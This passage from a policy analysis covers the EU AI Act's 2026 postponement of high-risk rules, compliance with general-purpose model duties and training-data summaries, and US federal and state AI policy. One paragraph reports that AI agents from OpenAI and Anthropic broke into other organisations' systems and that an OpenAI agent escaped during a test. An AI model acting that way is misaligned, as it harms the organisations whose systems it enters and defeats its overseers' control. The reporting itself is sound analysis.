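The ban on sexual images made the Act stricter. It covers systems designed to produce such material, and general image generators if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get it from them and the maker has not installed reasonable safeguards. A developer that sells one image model worldwide could comply by training it to refuse such requests, which would also protect people outside the EU. Filtering only the European service would protect fewer people. The ban has applied only since 2 December 2026, so nobody can yet say which approach developers prefer.

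Legislators also made the Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. For Google or OpenAI, this replaces up to 27 national authorities with one. Differences between national regulators probably delayed launches under the GDPR, so a single supervisor could make European launches easier regardless of when the high-risk rules take effect.

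### A practical delay or a retreat

There is a strong case that the EU delayed the rules for practical reasons. The law's recitals, which explain why it was passed, attribute the new dates to missing standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The EU's data protection authorities and the committee that represents employers, trade unions and other groups in EU lawmaking supported the proposal's general aim, although the data protection authorities opposed some of its details. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) points out that the change neither suspends the Act nor deregulates AI wholesale.

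Late standards explain the new dates but not why legislators weakened the literacy duty, which needed no standard. The Commission expected its proposal to save companies up to €429.5 million a year. More than half of that, €222.75 million, would have come from replacing companies' literacy duty with a task for governments, and between €68 million and €204 million from the new timetable. The Commission did not assess the proposal's wider impact, arguing that the changes were "technical in nature". The consumer group BEUC thinks they went much further. On the day of the proposal, Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a group that campaigns on financial regulation, told Euronews (2025) that the strategy was to "deregulate to accelerate" AI and that consumers would bear the consequences.

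Industry got only part of what it wanted. CCIA Europe got the fixed dates it had asked for, but it had also asked for twelve months to start marking AI-made content. The Commission proposed six and legislators allowed four. Legislators also rejected the Commission's plan to abolish registration for Annex III systems that their makers judge not to be high-risk, and kept a simpler form of registration instead. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reports that industry found the wider deregulation drive too slow, while digital-rights groups thought it went too far.

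The evidence for American pressure as a cause is weaker. The US government attacked EU digital rules throughout 2025, so the timing fits. But calls for simpler rules also came from inside the EU, including from national leaders and Mario Draghi's 2024 report on competitiveness, and the standards would have been late regardless of US policy. American pressure may have made the Commission more willing to reopen the Act, but the final text can be explained without it.

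Unlike the consumer groups, Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act overregulation. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because Brussels only gained more time. If she is right, the pressure to loosen the Act will return before December 2027.

The EU's motives matter to companies because they need to guess whether it will postpone the rules again. The recitals urge the Commission to have supporting measures ready in time to avoid further delays. But the Commission's guidance on monitoring systems after sale is not due until September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply. If most of the standards are still missing by then, the main argument for the 2026 postponement will apply equally in 2027. The EU's sustainability reporting rules are a discouraging precedent, since the EU first delayed them and then exempted most of the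 affected companies.

### How much a postponement saves

Suppose compliance costs a company 60 upfront and 15 a year afterwards. A 16-month delay saves 20 in yearly costs. A company that has not yet spent the 60 can also spend it later, which is worth about 4 at an interest rate of 5%, for a total saving of about 24.

If the company also believes there is a 40% chance that legislators will drop the rules before December 2027, waiting saves another 24 on average (40% of the 60), as much as the postponement itself saves. A company that had already spent the 60 saves only the 20, and may save less if its customers still ask for the documents.

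The postponement should therefore have the strongest effect on companies that had not started.

### Companies outside the EU that cite the Act

The best-known figures on the Act's reach abroad come from *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), a report by UNESCO and the Thomson Reuters Foundation, the news company's charitable arm. The report used a language model to search the public documents of 2,972 companies, including annual reports and privacy policies, for statements about AI. Analysts checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct their entries.

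Thirteen percent of the companies named a formal framework for governing AI, and 53% of those (about 205 companies, or 7% of the sample) cited the AI Act. One page gives the share naming a framework as 28.7%, but this is probably a misprint, because the same number appears later for a different question.

*How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari) reports that 47% of the companies that cite the Act are headquartered outside the EU. The Foundation called this a visible but "not yet broad-based" Brussels effect. American companies make up 35% of the foreign group, the largest share of any country, and information technology firms make up nearly 40%.

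Companies outside the EU make up 47% of those citing the Act, but they also make up most of the sample. About 96 companies outside the EU cite the Act, compared with about 109 inside it. Only 676 companies in the sample come from Europe excluding Britain, while 2,296 come from elsewhere. On these numbers, at least 16% of EU companies cite the Act, compared with at most about 4% of the others. The share is roughly 6% in North America and 2% in Asia.

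Hajdari's article opens by claiming that nearly half of the companies citing the Act have no legal obligation to follow it, but the location of a company's headquarters cannot show that. A California software firm that sells hiring tools in France must comply for its French customers, and may cite the Act for that reason alone. To find a de facto Brussels effect, researchers would have to check whether such a firm also applies the Act's procedures to systems it sells only in America, and the Foundation's data do not cover this.

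Citing the Act is also much easier than complying with it, since a company can name it in its annual report as an inspiration without having tested or documented any system. Only 12.4% of companies in the whole sample reported a policy requiring human oversight of AI systems, and 7% reported assessing the effects of AI on human rights. Even among the companies most engaged with the Act, fewer than one in four assess whether their AI could harm employees' rights. The contributed article *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* in The Brussels Times uses the same data to argue that critics dismissed the Brussels effect too soon, but concedes that "influence is not the same as impact".

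The Foundation began its project in 2024 and published this first report before the EU changed the law. The data therefore cover how companies described their plans while they still expected the high-risk rules to apply in August 2026, and cannot show a response to the postponement. They could serve as a baseline if the Foundation repeats the exercise with the same companies. A fall in the share of foreign firms citing the Act would suggest that the postponement had reduced the Act's influence, though some firms might just have stopped mentioning a distant deadline.

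Staff training would be a clearer test, because it costs money every year and legislators have now weakened the duty to provide it. Among the companies that cite the Act, 49.4% of those in the EU and 40.6% of those outside it offer retraining or AI literacy programmes. If they do so mainly because of the law rather than for their own needs, these shares should fall soon.

### Whether companies slowed their compliance work

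The available surveys of readiness for the Act also predate the change. The *European Employer Survey Report*, by the employment law firm Littler, covers more than 400 executives, in-house lawyers and personnel managers in Europe in autumn 2025. Eighteen percent said their organisations were very prepared for the Act, and 20% said they were not prepared at all. So in the months around the Commission's proposal, many employers had yet to do most of their spending, and these companies gain most from waiting.

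In April 2026, five months after the proposal, the compliance consultancy Sprinkling Act examined 50 European AI companies from the outside. Its *EU AI Act Readiness* (2026) classifies 74% of them as makers of high-risk systems and reports that 96% had published no position on the Act. Fourteen already held certificates or licences under other laws, such as those for medical devices, and none of the fourteen had worked out what the Act would add.

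The consultancy sells help with this problem, and the Act does not require companies to publish a position, so some might have prepared without saying so. Even if most of the 50 had done nothing, the screening does not show whether they had stopped because of the proposal or had never begun. It also covers only European companies, so it provides no evidence on whether foreign developers comply.

Lawyers' advice to foreign companies favours continuing to prepare for the EU rules. King & Spalding's *Reading Between the Lines*, written in April 2026 for providers outside the EU, calls the need for an extension a "structural deficiency" in the Act, but also a chance to talk to the AI Office early. Seyfarth's *Workplace AI* (2026), published a week before the amendment appeared in the Official Journal, tells multinational employers to use the delay to prepare and to build the EU rules into their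 global compliance systems. If clients did this, it would be a de facto Brussels effect, but law firms earn money from compliance work and have little reason to recommend a pause.

Company annual reports would be better evidence than any of this, and most large companies will publish their first ones covering the postponement in early 2027. A report that mentions a cancelled compliance programme, or no longer lists the Act as a risk, would indicate a response. The absence of both would be only weak evidence that a company had not responded, because documenting a few AI systems costs too little for a large company to report separately.

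Until then, both the claim that foreign developers slowed down after July 2026 and the claim that they carried on rest on reasoning about costs.

### Countries that copied the Act, and those that did not

The EU's postponement could also influence the few governments that were thinking of copying the Act. In 2025 Anda Bologa of CEPA, a Washington think tank, found that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks, and that Peru had passed two AI laws modelled on the EU's approach, though analysts doubted it could enforce them. Britain, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, Singapore and Switzerland had chosen lighter rules.

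| Country | What its legislators did | Could the EU's postponement have been the reason? |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Passed a lighter law in December 2024, in force since January 2026 | Not for the content, which they settled eleven months before the proposal |
| Canada | Let a bill similar to the Act lapse in January 2025 | No, the bill lapsed ten months before the proposal |
| Brazil | Senate passed a risk-based bill in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house | Not for the changes made by 2025, but possibly for later ones |
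| Norway | Chose to adopt the Act itself | No, but the new dates should apply there too |

South Korea's law uses the EU's language of risk and transparency but omits its demanding pre-launch checks. Developers of "high-impact" systems submit a risk review to a ministry, and the largest fine is 30 million won, about €21,000. The government has promised to impose no fines for at least the first year. This is a milder delay than the EU's postponement, because the duties themselves have applied since January.

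Canada's bill, already delayed by three years of argument, died when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament before resigning, which ended all unfinished bills. In Brazil, industry had persuaded senators to weaken some of the high-risk provisions before the EU proposed any change to its own. Brazil is the only one of these countries that still had a bill legislators could change to follow the EU's example. Bologa wrote before the Commission's proposal, so her comparison cannot show whether Brazil's legislators did so.

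Norway takes part in the EU's single market through the European Economic Area and routinely adopts most single-market laws. Its adoption of the Act is therefore weak evidence that foreign governments find the Act persuasive. The amending regulation also applies to the European Economic Area, so Norwegian companies should get the later dates.

The reasons Bologa collected for the Act's limited influence all predate the postponement. The law is complex, it came before international talks on AI rules had produced much, and it makes companies pay for checks before launch. The Act did have some imitators, and Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* cites a bill in Chile as an example of substantial copying.

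Crum concludes that the Act's influence abroad fits "experimentalist governance", in which jurisdictions try different rules for a shared problem and revise them as they learn from one another, better than it fits the Brussels effect. If that is right, foreign legislators may conclude from the postponement only that a government should have its technical standards ready before it sets a date for the duties that depend on them. They need not treat it as a sign that the EU has lost faith in its law.

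## The EU rules for general-purpose AI models, which were not postponed

The 2026 amendment left the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models on its original timetable. Developers have had duties under it since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on the rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. The Commission refused, and in November it proposed postponing only the high-risk rules.

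Foreign developers therefore saw the EU postpone the high-risk rules but not the general-purpose rules in the same law, though both were under much the same political pressure. The comparison is imperfect because the high-risk rules affect thousands of companies and the general-purpose rules affect a few dozen.

### What a developer must produce

A developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must write technical documentation on how it built and tested the model. The AI Office can ask for the documentation, and companies that build products on the model receive a version of it. The developer must also have a policy for respecting EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. The Act excuses most open-source developers from the documentation, but not from the copyright policy or the summary.

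Developers of the most capable models have extra duties because of what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists systemic risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI that escapes human control, damage to fundamental rights, and disasters involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material.

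Models that were on sale before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's newsletter. The duties applied to newer models immediately.

### A code of practice in place of standards

The high-risk rules were postponed largely because the technical standards were missing. No standards exist for general-purpose models either, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any, as the European Parliamentary Research Service notes. But independent experts had written a code of practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, three weeks before the duties began. Developers that sign and follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Others have to prove compliance another way. The code probably explains much of why the duties were not postponed, since nobody could argue that developers had no guidance.

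The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is meant for developers of systemic-risk models. Some 26 companies signed initially, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Some small firms have dropped off the list, but no leading developer has.

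PPC Land reported that Meta refused to sign the code, citing legal uncertainties. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, also objected that some of the code's measures went well beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and said that other parts of the code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions overreached. xAI must therefore show the AI Office by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

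Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek did not sign the code, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The legal reporter Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

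### Training-data summaries, before and after enforcement

The public cannot see most of what the chapter requires. Developers give technical documentation to regulators and business customers in confidence, and they can have a copyright policy without publishing it in full. The training-data summary is public, and it is the best available record of when developers complied.

Developers fill in a six-page template that the AI Office released on 24 July 2025. It covers the types and approximate amounts of data, the public and private datasets, material scraped from websites, users' data and synthetic data. It also covers the steps developers took to respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content. PYMNTS reports that for scraped material, developers must list the top 10% of domain names by volume.

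Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reported in December that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had all released major models in the EU since the duty to summarise training data began, but had not published a meaningful summary for any of them. Researchers at Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab, working with the Mozilla Foundation, then began counting such summaries.

| Date of count | Summaries found | Models that needed a summary and had none |
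|---|---|---|
| 12 January 2026 | 5 | Not counted |
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 20 |
| 2 December 2026 | 80 | 46 |

None of the five summaries in January came from a leading developer. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz presume in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) that companies were exploiting the year in which the duty existed but the Commission could not enforce it. Small teams of researchers and open-source developers had managed to fill in the template, so its release only nine days before the duty began does not explain a delay of more than half a year, though it might excuse a few late summaries.

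By the August count, five days after enforcement began, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI had all published summaries. This is the strongest evidence in this chapter about timing. The developers had every legal reason to publish in August 2025, but they waited until a fine was close. They may have hoped that the Commission would postpone these rules along with the high-risk ones, or they may simply have been indifferent to a rule without penalties. The dates are consistent with both explanations. In either case, delaying enforcement gives up much of what would be lost by delaying the rule itself.

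Summaries covered about two thirds of the models that needed one in August (39 of 59) and 63% in December (80 of 126). The December figure slightly overstates compliance, because about a dozen of the 80 summaries are for older Microsoft models, such as Phi-1 and Phi-2, which did not need one until August 2027. Microsoft could have waited to see whether the rule survived before writing them.

### How the lab grades a summary

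*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) breaks the template down into 242 questions, such as whether the developer identifies the exact model version and whether the contact address is a generic one. AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology* gives each question a weight from 1 to 25 according to how much a missing answer would hurt a reader. If a section had only two questions, weighted 25 and 1, a developer that answered only the first would score 96%.

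The lab turns the scores into two grades, one for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and one for usefulness (whether people can find and understand it). A score of 50% earns a C, which the lab labels "marginal", and 40% earns a D+, or "inadequate". The researchers chose the weights themselves, and they assume that an entry is true unless something in the summary contradicts it. A poor grade is an expert opinion that the developer may be in breach, and regulators may disagree.

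AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports the August grades for 38 of the 39 summaries. Most earned a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. The lab concluded that most developers were treating the summaries as a formality. No developer had named the specific websites it scraped, although the template asks for them. Most said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which edition, so an author cannot check whether a particular page was included. Google covered whole families of models with one document. OpenAI put its summaries on a general help page about the AI Act instead of with its model documentation.

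Maynard compared the filed summaries and found no official register of them and no outside check on their answers. The size bands are so wide that the summaries for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Muse Spark all list the highest band for every kind of data. The summary for SmolLM3, a small open model, also lists the highest band for text.

Small European developers publish the best summaries. In the December table of the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, every A for transparency went to Pleias, Aleph Alpha, OpenLLM France or the Swiss AI Initiative. These developers have less to lose by being open, since several publish their training data anyway.

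### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The Commission can now demand information, test models, restrict access to the EU market and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff.

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents foreign developers in the EU, describes the supervision before August as very cooperative. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with the copyright rules. These companies had not published a training-data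 summary or had not answered earlier informal questions. Some developers of the most advanced models also received questions about how they protect their models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. The Commission did not name the recipients. A company that does not answer a request can receive a second one and then a fine.

The lab also found summaries from more Chinese developers in the same months. On 7 August it had found one only from MiniMax. By 2 December it also had summaries from DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance, but still none from Alibaba, Baidu or Moonshot. The companies behind DeepSeek had told the Italian authority in early 2025 that European law did not apply to them. The AI Office's letters are the most likely reason for the change, but the only evidence is the order of events, because it is not publicly known who received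 one.

The Commission's language has hardened too. After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems in the summer, a spokesman said on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October the commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that the AI Office had sent requests for information on security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received them, and that the AI Office had found that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, as relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The requests cover the same subjects as the August questions, so they may be the same letters.

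Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents. Its duties apply to models that a company has placed on the EU market, and the OpenAI agent escaped during a test. The only steps made public so far are requests for information, not fines or orders to withdraw a model.

### What six developers publish

Developers' public documents allow a rough test of whether this chapter has had a de facto Brussels effect.

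| Developer | Code of practice | Safety framework | Law it is tied to | Training-data summaries found / missing, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed in full | Preparedness Framework; Frontier Governance Framework | None for the first; EU code and California's SB 53 for the second | 7 / 4 |
| Anthropic | Signed in full | Responsible Scaling Policy; Frontier Compliance Framework | None for the first; SB 53 and "other regulatory requirements" for the second | 9 / 6 |
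| Google | Signed in full | Frontier Safety Framework | Updated as EU and US deadlines approached | 2 / 14 |
| Meta | Refused | Frontier AI Framework | Updated as EU and US deadlines approached | 3 / 0 |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | Risk Management Framework | Updated as EU and US deadlines approached | 2 / 0 |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | None at the end of 2025 | None | 1 / 0 |

Signing the code did not predict who published summaries. Meta refused to sign but has no gaps on the lab's list. IBM signed in full, but the lab found none of the four summaries it expected from IBM. Google has 14 gaps, partly because it uses one document for several models, which the lab does not accept when the models differ. All six of Anthropic's gaps are for models older than the ones it has covered, so it apparently started with new releases and did not go back to earlier models.

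Developers write the summaries for the EU, on an EU form. Anyone in the world can read them, but only because a web page is hard to confine to one region. The summaries describe the model that the developer sells everywhere, so an American novelist learns as much from one as a French novelist does. This is a Brussels effect only in a very limited sense, because people outside the EU get the information without the legal right to demand it.

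Safety frameworks apply globally because a developer tests one model before selling it in many countries, so a test done to comply with EU rules also covers users elsewhere. It is hard to show that the EU rules caused the test. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, before the AI Act was law. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the model evaluation organisation METR, reports that sixteen companies promised such policies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and that twelve had published one by December 2025. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the code's safety measures with what companies were already doing. If the experts who drafted the code borrowed from industry, companies can comply with much of it without changing their practices.

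Some evidence nevertheless suggests that the law influenced developers. OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote a second framework for legal purposes, although they already had a voluntary one. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, reports that all five American developers published fuller frameworks as the deadlines approached, but that enforcement inside the companies was weak.

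The third is harmful manipulation, which the EU counts as a systemic risk and California's law does not mention. *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations* (Marchetti, 2026) cites critics who pointed out that OpenAI had dropped manipulation from the risk categories of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Anthropic presented its compliance framework in December 2025 as its answer to the California law, and *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) mentions cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats and loss of control. By July 2026 Anthropic was describing the same framework as also covering harmful manipulation. The addition most likely came from the EU code, whose enforcement was about to begin. Since Anthropic applies the framework to its frontier models wherever it sells them, this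 is a small but fairly clear de facto Brussels effect.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave DeepSeek and Alibaba an F for safety frameworks, and gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google a C+. By then, selling a model in Europe had not led DeepSeek to write a safety framework.

### California's SB 53 and the value of a second law

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

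| | EU code, safety chapter | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Sent to the AI Office; summary published where needed | Published, with redactions allowed |
| Before releasing a model | Report to the AI Office | Public transparency report |
| Serious incidents | Reported within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Reported within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Manipulation of the public | Covered | Not covered |
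| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation |

The law firm Freshfields describes the difference as one of method, with the EU relying on detailed requirements and submissions to a regulator. The two regimes share a core, however, and one document can serve both. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is a draft that a developer could adapt, based mainly on the EU code and also on other companies' policies and SB 53. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its complete framework under Californian law and the public summary of its longer EU framework, so the AI Office sees more than the public does.

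A reversal in one jurisdiction matters less to a developer if another jurisdiction requires the same practice. In the example from the first section, a worldwide redesign cost 40 once, and a separate version for the strict market cost 10 a year. If the chance of repeal is 30% a year, the rule lasts 3.3 years on average and the separate version costs 33, so the developer does not redesign. Now suppose a second jurisdiction has the same requirement, with its own 30% chance of repeal. The developer needs the strict version until both rules are repealed, which takes 4.7 years on average. The separate version then costs 47, so the redesign is cheaper, even though the first rule is as likely to be repealed as before.

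The calculation assumes that the two repeals are independent. If a single event ended both rules, the second rule would add nothing and the cost would fall back to 33. Different legislators and courts decide whether each law survives, but the US government has attacked the EU's digital rules and tried to override state AI laws, so the true figure lies between 33 and 47.

Gmeiner (2026) argues in *The Brussels Effect and the Limits of Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a master's thesis from Vienna, that American courts cannot review a company's choice to apply EU rules in the United States, because the First Amendment restrains governments, not firms. An American law with the same content, however, can be challenged in court. A second California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to post summaries of their training data (*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, 2026).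 xAI, which had refused the transparency and copyright chapters of the EU code, sued California over AB 2013 in December 2025.

Developers that have spent money to comply with a rule may come to want it applied to everyone. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that Congress write SB 53 and similar state laws into federal law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. Bradford predicted that exporters who had adapted to EU rules would lobby in this way. But the model for this federal law would be Californian, so EU rules can explain at most part of the proposal.

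### Whether anyone cut back

No leading developer visibly reduced its compliance with this chapter after the EU postponed the high-risk rules. The number of training-data summaries doubled between August and December. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, three weeks after Parliament and Council agreed on the postponement. In September the website tracker ConductAtlas found that OpenAI had removed no sentences from the page announcing the framework, but this finding does not cover the framework itself.

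Fabrizio's study of American electricity found less investment in states that had repealed a related policy. No similar effect is visible here, even though the same legislators reversed one part of the same law. Developers have much less at stake, though, because they lose little if a form they have filled in becomes unnecessary, whereas the owner of a wind farm is committed to it for decades.

The clearest retreat came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a commitment that no law required, to pause development unilaterally. The Future of Life Institute wants it to reverse the change. Over the same period, Anthropic expanded its framework for complying with two laws. OpenAI also cut back a voluntary policy in 2025, in its treatment of manipulation. Two examples cannot establish a general pattern, and competition between the companies would explain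 both without any influence from EU rules.

Many kinds of cutback would not show up in public documents. A company can leave a framework online after moving the staff who carried it out to other work. Outsiders cannot see the technical documentation, the reports to the AI Office or the budget for safety testing, or tell whether a developer ran a test because of the EU, because of California or because its engineers wanted the result. Cutbacks would be easier to detect in training-data summaries, because a developer has to write a new one for each new model. If the EU repealed that duty, the first major models released afterwards without a summary would show the effect within months.

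## The United States: a repealed federal order, changing state laws and pressure against foreign rules

President Joe Biden created a federal duty for developers of the most capable AI models on 30 October 2023 with Executive Order 14110. Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A new president can cancel an executive order without a vote in Congress.

### What the 2023 order asked of developers

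Most of the order, published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), gave tasks to federal agencies. One section set out the main duties for companies. A company developing a "dual-use foundation model" had to tell the Commerce Department about its training runs, how it protected them, who held the finished model's weights, and how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous abilities. Dual-use foundation models were large general models that could seriously threaten security, for example by making it much easier for non-experts to design biological weapons. Until the department chose another measure, the reporting threshold was 10²⁶ computing operations in training, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data.

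The section set no standard that a model had to meet and gave the government no power to stop a release. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence.

In January 2024 the department sent a compulsory survey to the companies it had identified. In September it proposed requiring quarterly reports (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, Federal Register, 2024). It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that the reports would take all new respondents together 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or eight weeks of one employee's time. The rule was still a proposal when Trump repealed the order.

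The EU's AI Act applies to foreign developers because they sell in Europe, whereas the American reporting duty depended on the developer's legal status or location. The proposed rule covered US citizens and residents, companies organised under US law, and anyone located in the United States. A developer in Paris or Hangzhou with no American company did not have to report, however many Americans used its model.

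The order did try to reach foreign developers through their suppliers. It directed the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American cloud providers to report any foreign person who trained a very large model on their computers. The department proposed the rule in January 2024 but had not finalized it a year later.

No non-US developer is known to have changed its conduct because of the order. In May 2024 several, including Mistral of France and Zhipu of China, promised to publish safety policies, but they did so at the Seoul summit, which South Korea and Britain hosted. American diplomacy may have influenced those promises, though the reporting duty could not have, because it did not apply to these companies.

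### Federal testing after the repeal

The government continued testing models after the order was repealed. In August 2024 the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up soon after the order, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before and after release. The second Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and kept the agreements. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who called them "ongoing", under updated terms.

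On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed testing agreements with three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers can see what the models can do.

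Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, changed the White House's approach. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, which executives and some of Trump's advisers thought was too long, according to CIO Dive. The publication calls the order "a striking about-face".

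| | October 2023 order | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding | Voluntary |
| What the government receives | Reports on training, security and test results | Access to the model itself |
| Which models | Above 10²⁶ operations | Those that pass a classified test of cyber capability |
| Main concerns | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control | Cyberattacks |
| Detailed rules | Published as a proposal, open to comment | Finished in August 2026, unpublished |

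The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some tasks in the new order resemble those in the rescinded one, but that the emphasis has moved from AI safety to security. Participating companies may also face more probing questions about their models' design and training data.

Commentators disagree about how voluntary the reviews are. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that the June order expressly creates no licensing requirement. But ten days after the order was signed, the government used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend two models. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, and said the government had asked it to limit the release. The administration cleared a wider launch on about 8 July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress,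 a think tank close to the Democratic Party, concludes that the programme is voluntary in name only. That goes further than the documented facts, which are that one company held back a launch for about two weeks at the government's request, just after the government had acted against a competitor. OpenAI had a strong reason to agree, and outsiders don't know what would have happened if it had refused.

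The developers who have seen the draft framework are American. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that went to Washington on 4 August to review it. The framework leaves out open models, so it does not cover the leading Chinese ones. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy as saying it was "never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". CAISI can download and test such models without the developers' help, as it did with DeepSeek's in 2025.

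### What developers kept and what they removed

In July 2023, before the order, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and others voluntarily promised the Biden White House that they would, among other things, test their systems before release and protect them from theft. In March 2025 the watchdog group The Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had deleted these commitments from its website. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company still intended to honour them, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025).

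The deletion came about six weeks after the repeal, so a link is plausible. Anthropic lost nothing by it, and the promise was easy to delete because the company had made much the same promise to several other governments. In August 2025 Anthropic wrote that the voluntary frameworks it had joined overlapped considerably in their core requirements. On its page about those commitments, Anthropic ties its certified AI management system to promises it made through the G7 and at the Seoul summit.

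Two other lapses that spring concerned publication. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety document about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a safety report, saying the model was not at the frontier. Neither lapse would have breached the repealed order, which required reports to the government, not the public. Both companies were also releasing models quickly amid strong competition, which could have caused these lapses even without a change of president.

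Competition also explains why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026 better than the order's repeal does. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* reports the reasoning that a developer that stopped alone would fall behind others while doing little to reduce the overall risk. That reasoning would have applied equally if the order had remained in force.

Outsiders cannot tell whether companies kept sending the Commerce Department the information that the 2023 order had required, because the reports were confidential. Companies with testing agreements gave the government their models, which are more useful to it than written summaries, but the agreements concentrate on national security. CAISI's tests would therefore not reveal whether developers had cut back their work on bias and discrimination, which the order also addressed.

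### Colorado's law changed before it applied

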